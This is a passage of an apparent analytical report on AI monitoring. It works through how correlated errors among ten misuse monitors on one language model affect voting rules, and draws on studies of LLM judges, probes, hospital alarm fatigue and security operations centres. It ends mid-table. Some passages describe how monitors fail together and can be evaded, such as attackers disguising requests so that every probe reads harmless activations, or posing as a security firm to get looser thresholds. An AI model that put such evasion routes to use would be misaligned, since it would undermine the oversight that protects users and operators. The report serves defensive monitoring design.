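To apply the same idea to the company's example, suppose each session has its own difficulty $\theta$, the chance that any one monitor gets it wrong, and that the monitors err independently once $\theta$ is fixed. The correlation between two monitors' errors is then $\operatorname{Var}(\theta)/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the average error rate.

A convenient assumption is that $\theta$ follows a beta distribution, which has two parameters, $a$ and $b$. Its mean is $a/(a+b)$, and it produces a correlation of $1/(a+b+1)$. To get a chosen $p$ and $\rho$, set

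$$a = p\left(\frac{1}{\rho}-1\right), \qquad b = (1-p)\left(\frac{1}{\rho}-1\right)$$

Averaging over all values of $\theta$ gives the *beta-binomial* probability that exactly $j$ of $n$ monitors are wrong, where $B$ is the beta function:

$$P(j) = \binom{n}{j}\frac{B(a+j,\;b+n-j)}{B(a,\;b)}$$

For harmless sessions, $p$ is 0.01. With $\rho = 0.3$, $a$ is 0.0233 and $b$ is 2.31. For $j=0$, the formula simplifies to a product of ten fractions:

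$$P(0) = \frac{2.31}{2.333}\times\frac{3.31}{3.333}\times\cdots\times\frac{11.31}{11.333} = 0.9576$$

At least one monitor therefore fires on the other 4.24%, or about 42,400 harmless sessions a day. For harmful sessions a mistake is a miss, so $p$ is 0.3, $a$ is 0.7 and $b$ is 1.633. The chance that all ten miss is

$$P(10) = \frac{0.7}{2.333}\times\frac{1.7}{3.333}\times\cdots\times\frac{9.7}{11.333} = 0.018$$

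The any-alarm rule then catches 98.2% of harmful sessions. Adding up $P(j)$ over the numbers of mistakes that each voting rule allows gives the new results for those rules.

| Votes needed, of 10 | False alarms a day, independent | False alarms a day, $\rho=0.3$ | Harmful sessions caught of 10, independent | Harmful sessions caught of 10, $\rho=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95,600 | 42,400 | almost 10 | 9.8 |
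| 2 | 4,270 | 22,700 | almost 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 114 | 13,860 | 9.98 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 5,490 | 9.5 | 7.9 |
| 9 | practically none | 423 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 10 | practically none | 119 | 0.3 | 2.4 |

The any-alarm rule detects almost as many harmful sessions as before, with fewer than half as many false alarms. The three-vote rule produces about 120 times as many false alarms as before, and its precision falls from 8% to 0.07%, the same as a single monitor's. To stay within 500 reviews at the original thresholds, the company would now have to require nine votes, and it would catch four out of ten harmful sessions.

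Raising the thresholds does not fix the any-alarm rule either. Suppose ten monitors have their thresholds raised so that together they raise a total of 500 false alarms a day. If their detections have a correlation of 0.3, they catch about half of the harmful sessions instead of 80%.

Staged review performs best when monitors make the same mistakes. With the any-alarm rule as the first stage, the reviewer reads about 42,400 sessions a day instead of 95,600. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the monitors' and it keeps the same 95% detection rate and 0.5% false alarm rate, it sends people 212 false alarms and 9.3 harmful sessions a day.

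All these figures also depend on the beta distribution. If all ten monitors instead gave the same result on a random 30% of sessions and were independent on the rest, every pair would still have a correlation of 0.3, but the share of harmful sessions that all ten miss would rise from 1.8% to 9%. All ten would also fire on about 3,000 harmless sessions a day, so even requiring all ten votes would not bring false alarms down to 500.

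Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that for three or more models, pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them fail. All 67 language models Chen tested failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the average pairwise correlation predicted 2.1%, and one fitted to every pair separately predicted 2.3%. Seventeen problems are few, and some of the failures may come from the automatic grader, since a wrong answer key would make every model fail at once. Still, the gap suggests that pairwise correlations can understate how often all the monitors in a large set fail together.

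### What ten scores are worth

A combined score also loses value when the monitors' scores move together. Suppose the scores of $n$ equally good monitors follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, harmful sessions score $\mu$ higher on average, and within each kind of session every pair of scores has correlation $r$. When the company adds up the scores, the gap between the averages is $n\mu$. The variance of the sum has $n$ terms equal to 1 and $n(n-1)$ terms equal to $r$, so

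$$d'_n = \frac{n\mu}{\sqrt{n+n(n-1)r}} = \mu\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}}$$

With independent scores, $d'$ was $\mu\sqrt{n}$, so the fraction under the root is the *effective number of monitors*, the number of independent monitors that would separate the sessions equally well. Ten monitors are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones at $r=0.3$ and 1.2 at $r=0.8$. The effective number cannot exceed $1/r$, however many monitors the company adds.

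The score correlation $r$ is not the error correlation $\rho$. Two scores can rise and fall together without crossing their thresholds on the same sessions, especially when the thresholds are high. The same $r$ therefore produces a different $\rho$ for false alarms and for misses:

| Score correlation $r$ | Effective monitors, of 10 | $\rho$ for false alarms at 1% | $\rho$ for misses at 30% | Harmful sessions the summed score catches, of 10, with 500 false alarms a day |
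|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | almost 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 9.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 4.4 |

Under these bell curves, a false alarm correlation of 0.3 requires a score correlation of about 0.74. Ten monitors would then be equivalent to only 1.3 independent ones, and their summed score would catch just under five harmful sessions out of ten. The any-alarm rule with raised thresholds catches about as many, and the nine-vote rule slightly fewer. A single monitor allowed the same false alarm rate catches 3.3 out of ten. When mistakes overlap this much, the rule for combining the monitors matters much less than it did when they were independent.

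Confusing the two correlations can cause large errors. In Chen's mathematics test, the average correlation between the models' right-or-wrong results was 0.53, while the correlation between the hypothetical scores behind those results was 0.78. Using 0.53 instead of 0.78 gives a predicted rate of 0.16% for all models failing, less than a thirtieth of the true rate.

### Shared mistakes among language models

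Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when random choice would give 33%. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

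This measure doesn't carry over directly to monitors. A monitor has only one way to be wrong about a session, so two monitors that are wrong about the same session always agree. The relevant question for monitors is whether they are wrong about the same sessions.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far AI judges make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. Kohli put this into the formula for the effective number, with votes in place of scores, and found that the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, while nine independent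 judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

Kohli found that more sophisticated ways of counting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers. This is evidence against the idea that a better combination rule can make up for shared mistakes.

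In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, the best single model on 90.5%, and at least one model on 98.4%. Majority voting discards a correct answer that only one model gives, which is the kind of answer the any-alarm rule depends on. But a lone alarm is usually false when harmful sessions are rare, so the company can't simply trust whichever monitor disagrees with the rest.

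Correlations can be even higher when models give numbers instead of votes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At 0.77, three forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

An error correlation of 0.3 is therefore not pessimistic. However, Kohli's judges were wrong about a third of the time, and monitors with a 1% false alarm rate may behave differently. Under the bell curves, scores that give an error correlation of 0.39 at Kohli's error rates would give only about 0.18 at a 1% false alarm rate. The lower correlation hardly helps the three-vote rule, which would still produce about 11,300 false alarms a day under the beta-binomial model.

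### Probes that read the same model

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* reports the closest measurements for internal-state monitors. It tested probes on 15 open-weight models. Each probe classified statements as true or false, and the paper measured how often two probes both labeled a false statement as true, which is a shared miss if the probes are meant to detect lies.

The error correlation was 0.28 for the simplest probes, whose weights are the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, and 0.25 for the models' own yes-or-no answers. Both probes in a pair accepted the same false statement in 9.1% of cases, compared with 13.3% for pairs of answers at matched thresholds. The probes did better because each one was more accurate. Reading activations did not make their mistakes more independent.

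The company's ten monitors all read the same model, so they have more causes of error in common than those pairs of probes, which read two different models. A probe can only detect what the activations contain. If an attacker disguises a request so well that the model processes it as harmless, all ten probes receive activations that look harmless. Putting the probes on different layers helps only partly, because the layers are not independent.

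Probes built by one team also tend to learn from the same examples. If the training set lacks a certain kind of attack, none of the probes has learned to recognise it. If the word "exploit" appears mostly in harmful examples, all the probes may learn to flag it.

A change in traffic can raise every monitor's score at once. If a new feature brings in longer documents, every probe that reports its highest token score has more chances to raise a false alarm, as Google's rejected probe did on long prompts. Monitors that look nearly independent in testing can therefore become correlated when traffic changes. In the study of 15 models, detectors of shared errors became much less reliable on unfamiliar datasets, and some ranked statements worse than chance.

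Probes for different harms probably share fewer false alarms than ten probes for the same harm, since biology questions and malware have little in common. None of these experiments measured that, or ran several probes for different harms on one model's real traffic. The true correlation for a set like the company's could be well above or below 0.3.

### What makes monitors differ

Using different models has the best support, though the benefit is modest. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five languages with three kinds of prompt. They compared the actual gain from majority voting with the gain that independent failures would have given. For groups of five programs:

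| What varied within the group | Share of the possible gain when it was the same | Share when it differed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt | 42% | 44% |

Asking one model in different ways evidently did little to reduce shared failures. Failures also coincided more often on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest allowed size. This is discouraging for monitoring, because attackers look for unusual inputs.

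Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways than weaker ones. They counted shared failures and adjusted for how often each program failed, while Kim and colleagues, whose result seemingly contradicts theirs, counted matching wrong answers. A group's performance also depends on how good its programs are, as well as how varied. Voting improved mixed groups more, but they solved 91% of their problems, while groups of five programs from one model solved 94%.

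The study of probes on 15 models also found that lowering error correlation did little to reduce shared mistakes. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the error correlation of the simplest probes from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. This is because the $p_1p_2$ term in the two-monitor formula, which depends only on accuracy, accounts for about half of the shared mistakes.

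Training two probes on separate halves of the data lowered the correlation between their errors by 0.043 for one type of probe and not at all for the other. It didn't reduce the share of false statements that both probes accepted. The two halves came from the same datasets, so any kind of example missing from those datasets was missing from both probes' training. Having different people collect examples from different sources might reduce shared errors more, but this experiment didn't test that.

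Anthropic's pairing of a probe with a text classifier suggests that combining monitors that read different things is more promising. Both receive the same input, but only the probe has access to the model's internal processing.

Testing the actual monitors is more useful than following general rules about their design. The share of false statements that both probes in a pair accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% depending on the model and dataset, while same-family and mixed-family pairs differed by only one percentage point. A company with twenty candidate monitors would probably do better to measure how often they make the same mistakes, and choose a set on that basis, than to rely on their having different designs.

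### What a company could measure

The company can easily measure how often monitors make the same mistake on harmless sessions. It can record all ten scores for every session, including those that raise no alarm, and count how many sessions get one vote, two votes and so on up to ten. This requires almost no labels, because all but about ten of the million daily sessions are harmless. In 10,000 sessions, roughly a quarter of an hour of traffic, independent monitors would give three or more votes to about one session. Under the beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.3, they would give three or more votes to about 139. The company should repeat the count as traffic changes and keep the full vote counts, since pairwise correlations can fail to show that all ten monitors fire on some sessions.

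Shared misses are much harder to measure than shared false alarms. Attacks that all ten monitors miss raise no alarm, so the company has to test with known attacks, preferably of kinds that did not appear in the monitors' training data. A modest number of attacks can rule out the highest rates of shared misses. If 9% of attacks got past all ten monitors, there would be only a 5% chance that every one of 32 independent test attacks would be caught by at least one monitor. Ruling out a rate of 1.8% with the same confidence takes about 163 attacks. Wrong labels would distort the result, since a harmless conversation labelled as an attack looks like a miss shared by every monitor.

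*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* also describes a check that needs no labels. The researchers gave two probes a statement and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both probes label both statements true, they must have made the same mistake. On three of the datasets, the check found between 5% and 39% of the probes' shared errors. It missed cases where both probes labelled the false statement true and the true one false. It would also be hard to apply to misuse, because a harmful session has no natural opposite.

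No realistic test could confirm that the monitors are fully independent. Ten independent monitors would all miss about six in a million harmful sessions, so the company would need around 500,000 harmful sessions, with none missed by all ten, to support that figure. At ten a day, collecting them would take almost 140 years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli likewise concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence in software on which lives depend, where failures have to be that rare.

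## What false alarms do to hospital staff

A limit of 500 reviews a day assumes that staff examine the last alarm as carefully as the first, however many of the earlier ones were false. People who favor alarming when any monitor fires need this assumption most, because they count a false alarm as a few minutes of an analyst's time. Their opponents reply that someone who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms answers the next one late or not at all, so false alarms themselves cause misses. If $D$ is the share of harmful sessions that reach people, and $r$ is the share of those that people recognise and act on, the company finds only

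$$D_{\text{found}} = D \times r$$

An extra monitor raises $D$. If its false alarms lower $r$ by a larger proportion, the company finds fewer harmful sessions than it did without the monitor.

Researchers have measured this most closely in hospitals, whose bedside monitors follow an any-alarm rule.

### How many alarms a monitor produces

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco throughout March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients. Their monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, most of which were silent messages on a screen. The 381,560 audible alarms averaged 187 a day per occupied bed, about one every eight minutes.

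Four nurse scientists then judged all 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythm disturbances and found 88.8% of them false, a precision of about 11%. About a third of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, were false, compared with 97% of those for an abnormally slow rhythm from the heart's lower chambers.

A few patients accounted for many of the alarms. One produced 45% of the alarms that the nurses judged, because most of the electrodes picked up only a weak signal and the monitor failed to count heartbeats. Another had a persistent irregular rhythm and a heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the alarm limit of 130. That patient's monitor raised 211 alarms an hour for six days, and nobody had changed the settings.

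Even a true alarm may need no response. Drew and colleagues counted 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. Hospital researchers therefore often ask whether an alarm was *actionable*, meaning that staff needed to act on it. Monitors on a language model can have the same problem, for instance when one correctly detects malware that a security firm is entitled to analyse.

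### Slower answers after many alarms

In 2010, the American press reported the death of a hospital patient whose heart stopped after a monitor had sounded several low heart rate alarms. No one working on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that *alarm fatigue*, in which staff respond less to alarms because there are too many, had contributed to the death. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a 2025 review, found no universally accepted definition of the term, and one death cannot show how often false alarms lead to missed emergencies.

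For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues placed up to six cameras in each patient's room at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. They filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours, during which 5,070 alarms sounded. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87.1% in intensive care and 99.0% on an ordinary ward were not actionable.

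They then looked at potentially critical alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room, and timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in. They compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours:

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Response time, intensive care | Response time, ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
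| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

These times come from a statistical model fitted to 647 alarms, only 27 of which were in the highest intensive care group. The difference between the middle and highest groups was not statistically significant in either setting. On the ward, the observed median response time was lowest after 80 or more alarms, at 8.3 minutes, but a quarter of responses in that group took longer than 57 minutes.

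The pattern fits alarm fatigue but doesn't establish it. Bonafide and colleagues had too small a sample to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were. A nurse whose patient sets off 80 alarms may be busier, and may also have good reason to wait, having just seen that this patient's alarms mean little. Most alarms sent the nurse a text message with only the room number and the word "monitor", so a nurse elsewhere on the ward could not tell from it whether a heart had stopped or a sensor had slipped. The study did not measure whether slow responses harmed anyone.

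The same group later filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 patients. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that 50 of 11,745 alarms were critical, and that nurses answered those in about a minute on average. AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time* (2017), a summary by a US government health agency, gives an average of more than ten minutes for all alarms. More than 99% of alarms needed no action, but nurses did not treat them all alike. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that nurses also responded faster if they had earlier responded to an alarm that needed intervention. These results count against the simplest version of the argument that false alarms cause misses. Staff can become much slower on average and still reach real emergencies quickly, as long as they have some way to tell which alarms those are.

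### Overload and learned distrust

People can fail to respond to alarms because they have too many to sort through in time (*overload*) or because they have learned from experience that the alarms are usually wrong (*learned distrust*). These problems need different remedies. If the company with a million sessions a day doubled its staff, that would ease overload by halving the number of alarms each analyst had to read, but it wouldn't address learned distrust, because the same share of alarms would be false.

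Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for the causes of alert fatigue in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians' software had shown them about 1.27 million reminders, for example to give a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The researchers distinguished overload from *desensitisation*, in which people respond less and less to an alert merely because they have seen it before.

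Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept reminders for every five-percentage-point increase in the share that repeated an earlier reminder about the same patient that year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Ancker and colleagues could follow only six newly introduced reminders over time. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for just one, a flu vaccine reminder, and patients seen late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere.

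Ancker and colleagues read these results as evidence for overload and against desensitisation. Clinicians rejected repeats of a reminder 88% of the time if they had rejected the first one, compared with 52% if they had accepted it. This fits learned distrust at least as well as overload, since a reminder that a clinician has already rejected for the same patient is unlikely to be useful the second time. The researchers did not check whether the rejections were mistakes, and many were probably sound.

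Staff can distrust alerts without being overloaded by them. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said that the alerts in the hospital's records system were ineffective, so staff didn't rely on them and felt no fatigue. A survey that measured only fatigue would miss this distrust, even though those alerts presumably prevent very little harm.

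### Probability matching

Laboratory experiments can separate distrust from workload by fixing how often alarms are true. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true, which psychologists call *probability matching*. The other 10% answered all alarms or none.

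Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy if nothing distinguishes true alarms from false ones. Suppose one alarm in ten is true. Someone who ignores every alarm is right 90% of the time. Someone who answers a random tenth of them is right $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9$, or 82%, of the time and misses nine out of ten true alarms. Answering every alarm makes sense when a miss does more than nine times as much harm as a false response.

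Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested a wider range of precision in a simulated chemical plant. Participants did arithmetic while an alarm system checked containers of the product. When 10% of alarms were true, participants answered about 16% of them by the second half of the test. Participants varied widely, however. Of the 35 whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all.

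Applied to the company's example, matching would change which arrangement works best. If reviewers act on a random share of alarms equal to the precision, $r$ equals the precision:

| Arrangement | Alarms for people, a day | True alarms among them | Precision | True alarms acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor at 1% | 10,007 | 7 | 0.07% | one every seven months |
| One monitor at 0.05% | 503 | 3.3 | 0.7% | one every six or seven weeks |
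| Ten monitors for the same harms, then a machine reviewer | 488 | 9.5 | 1.9% | one every five days |
| One monitor at 1%, then a machine reviewer | 57 | 6.7 | 12% | four every five days |

The nine extra monitors flag 2.8 more harmful sessions a day for human review, but reviewers then find only about a quarter as many as before. This is the strongest case for treating false alarms as a cause of misses, but it extrapolates far beyond the two experiments, in which precision never fell below 10%. The participants also had no way to check an alarm, whereas reviewers can read a session before deciding.

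Manzey and colleagues ran further experiments in which participants could check an alarm by opening a second display, which took about eight seconds and always gave the right answer. Even when 90% of alarms were false, participants now checked nearly all of them and made the right decision on 98%. No participant ignored more than 90% of alarms. Increasing the time a check took to about 14 seconds changed little. But when participants had a third simultaneous task, the group whose alarms were 90% false again ignored most of them, and three of the 12 people in that group ignored more than 90%.

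People will evidently tolerate very low precision if they have time to check the alarms and checking is quick. Overload and distrust also reinforce each other, because people who are short of time rely on what they already believe about the alarms.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. It kills many hospital patients, and early treatment helps. The software company Epic Systems sells a model that uses hospital records to calculate each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals had installed it by 2021. That year, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a University of Michigan study, compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays.

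Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%. At the threshold the study examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%, and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. It caught the other 843 cases but also flagged 17% of the patients without sepsis, so an alert only about doubled the odds that a patient had the condition. An alert from one of the company's monitors multiplies the odds of a harmful session by 70. A far larger share of the sepsis model's alerts are correct only because sepsis is more than 6,000 times as common in hospital as harmful sessions are in the company's traffic.

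The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the tool's precision was 12% and that doctors would have had to examine eight patients for each case of sepsis. Hospital Pharmacy Europe reports 109 patients for the same study. The figure of eight counts each patient once, at the first alert, and includes sepsis at any later point in the stay. The number rises steeply if doctors return at every alert to look for sepsis that is about to develop.

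Many of the correct alerts were also of little use. The model identified only 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 patients it flagged. Doctors already suspected infection in most of the other sepsis patients it identified.

The study compared scores with records and did not observe how doctors and nurses reacted to alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* provides some evidence of their reactions. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many. While the alerts were off, the model's detection rate in practice was zero. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes another hospital, where an earlier alert had produced so many false alarms that clinicians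 disengaged. With that in mind, the team accepted a threshold for the replacement alert that caught 76% of cases instead of the 80% they had aimed for.

Epic has since released a second version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, with thresholds that caught 60% of cases. Precision per visit was between 13% and 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. Staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours after the first greatly reduced their number, which would relieve overload. Precision stayed low, though, so silencing would do little about distrust.

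### Attempts to cut the alarms

Besides comparing signals, as the heart alarm competition did, hospitals can widen the alarm limits, make the monitor wait before it sounds, or adjust the limits to each patient. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* uses one unit's alarm records to estimate the effect of the first two. Lowering the oxygen limit from 90% to 88% would remove up to 30% of low-oxygen alarms, a ten-second delay would remove up to 42%, and both together would remove up to 55%. For slow heart rates, a lower limit and a delay would together remove up to 97% of alarms. These figures are maximums because the records do not show which patients would have kept getting worse. Doctors also disagree about how low the limits can safely go.

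Delaying alarms looks promising because most are brief. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) counted 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have prevented nearly all of those, but would also have delayed every genuine alarm by half a minute.

Adjusting alarm limits to the patient would have helped most with the patient whose monitor raised 211 alarms an hour, but staff often don't make these adjustments. *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* found that only half of the patients had their heart rate limits changed, usually too late and in response to alarms.

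The measured reductions in alarms are smaller than the estimates. *Noise in the Intensive Care Unit* (2026) cites a review of 11 studies in which individual alarm limits and delays cut the number of alarms by 15% to 35% and staff became more responsive. Even if every alarm removed had been false, a 35% cut in the heart rhythm alarms that Drew and colleagues judged would have raised precision only from 11% to 17%. In *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service*, Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) found that new default settings and a standard training session were not enough to reduce alarm fatigue in one intensive care unit. Training can change how nurses respond without removing any alarms. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, the share of alarms that nurses answered effectively rose from 38.9% to 46.9% after they received a manual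 on managing alarms.

It is still unclear whether cutting alarms helps or harms patients. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) reviewed nine studies and found less alarm fatigue and better alarm management, but the studies rarely measured what happened to patients. Newer equipment has not removed the problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, and 30 of the studies reported mainly negative effects. Staff ignored some alarms, including ones that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and sometimes deliberately switched alarms off.

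### From the bedside to a queue of transcripts

A company can learn little about its own reviewers from the Philadelphia response times. A nurse hears an alarm while doing something else and has to choose between the two, whereas a person whose job is to review flagged sessions usually works through a queue. The comparison is closer when an alarm halts an agent mid-task and someone has to decide quickly whether it may continue.

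A nurse can also look at the patient and often tell at a glance whether the heart has stopped. The nurse may also know that a particular child always sets off the oxygen alarm when feeding. The company's reviewer needs five minutes to read a session and may still be unable to tell whether the user is a criminal or a security engineer. Manzey's participants kept checking doubtful alarms when the check took 8 or 14 seconds and was always right. None of these studies tested a check that takes minutes and can be wrong.

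Reviewers of AI sessions may come to distrust alarms even more than hospital staff do, because they find out slowly, if at all, whether an alarm was real. A nurse who wrongly dismisses an alarm may discover the mistake when the patient collapses, but a reviewer who wrongly dismisses a harmful session may never find out, and will remember it as one more false alarm. True cases are also much rarer than in hospitals. With one monitor at its original threshold, a reviewer who read 100 flagged sessions a day would see a harmful one about every two weeks, and might not recognise it.

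Low precision is therefore at least as likely to breed distrust among people who review alarms about an AI system as among nurses, though we can't estimate the difference from hospital studies. This is a reason to have a language model review the alarms before a human does. A model that reads each session afresh doesn't remember earlier false alarms, so it won't come to expect more of them.

The hospital results on repeated alarms and on individual patients who set off many alarms probably carry over more directly. A few customers who test malware professionally could produce a large share of the company's false alarms, as one patient did in San Francisco. The company could send all of a customer's alarms to one reviewer as a single case, and include which monitor fired and how high the score was, rather than only where the alarm came from. It could also raise the thresholds for that customer,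 much as a nurse adjusts a patient's limits. This is riskier than in a hospital, because an attacker who learns about the higher thresholds could pose as a security firm or steal a real firm's account.

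## What false alarms do in security operations centres

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for break-ins. Its work is more like monitoring an AI system than nursing is. Analysts face a queue of alarms from many detectors, real attacks are very rare, attackers change their methods to avoid detection, and it can take weeks to find out what happened in a case.

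### From detector to investigation

Detectors compare activity with rules, often called *signatures*, that describe known attacks, and produce an alert for every match. A central system collects the alerts, adds other records, and raises an alarm when they fit a pattern analysts have defined, such as two detectors reporting the same machine within an hour. Junior analysts then *triage* the alarms, dismissing most and passing the suspicious ones to more experienced colleagues, who investigate and decide how to respond. A centre therefore uses all three ways of combining monitors: any detector can produce an alert, the central system checks for agreement, and people review in stages.

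In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres, five of them in Britain. They recruited participants through their own institutional contacts, so the answers may not be typical. Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools frequently report attacks that aren't there, and 18 agreed that automated systems can't do the first analysis alone.

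The interviewed analysts had much more trust in alarms that combined several sources than in alerts from any single detector. This gives some support for requiring monitors to agree, although the analysts had usually written the combining rules themselves, for a network they knew well.

Triage also depends on what analysts are rewarded and penalised for. Some analysts who monitor networks for paying customers said they forward nearly everything suspicious, because a missed attack could lead to a fine or make them look incompetent. Other centres judge analysts by the number of cases they close, which rewards quick dismissals.

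In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one centre real alarms from their own queue. The employees judged 83% of the alarms correctly but could seldom give a correct reason. That is a problem for staged review, where the next reviewer may have little more than the previous reviewer's reason to work from. If reviewers at the company with a million sessions misjudged 17% of harmless sessions, they would send about 80 harmless sessions from a queue of 500 to a full investigation.

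### What counts as a false alarm

The "99%" in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper comes from one lead analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that are false. The researchers asked analysts what they meant by a false alarm and found that most were *benign triggers*, in which the detector correctly found what it was built to detect, but the organisation had a legitimate reason for the activity. For example, a rule that detects outdated versions of Java fires constantly at companies that knowingly run old software.

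A false alarm in the narrower sense involves no security event. One interviewee had a customer who sold folding tables. Each sale set off an alarm for an attack on the customer's database, because the phrase "drop table" is also a database command that deletes data. The centre couldn't switch off the detection rule because real attacks use the same words.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, measured how common each kind of alert is. They obtained 115.6 million network alerts from 1,329 days between April 2018 and July 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. They investigated the causes of the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 onwards with the centre's analysts. They counted 1,114 alerts from successful attacks, 3.9 million from failed attempts and 7.1 million benign triggers. They couldn't explain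 the other 3.4 million.

The precision of these alerts depends almost entirely on which of them count as true:

| What counts as a true alert | True alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| A successful attack | 1,114 | 0.008% |
| Any attack, successful or not | 3.9 million | 27% |
| Any event that correctly matched a rule | 11.0 million | 76% |

The third definition is generous because the benign triggers include 2.6 million notices, mostly about logging failures. The first may be slightly too strict because the unexplained alerts could include attacks that nobody noticed. By the first definition, an alert in Illinois was about one-ninth as likely to be true as an alarm from one of the company's monitors.

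Voting among monitors doesn't remove false alarms caused by benign triggers. When a security firm asks a model to analyse live malware, every good malware monitor should react, so the alarms coincide and survive a vote. Better training on malware wouldn't help, because the monitors already identify the content correctly. Reviewers need to know who the customer is and why they want the analysis.

### Attacks among the alerts

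Eleven successful attacks happened during the four years. Yang and colleagues could match five of them to specific alerts:

| Attack | Alerts it set off | All alerts that day |
|---|---|---|
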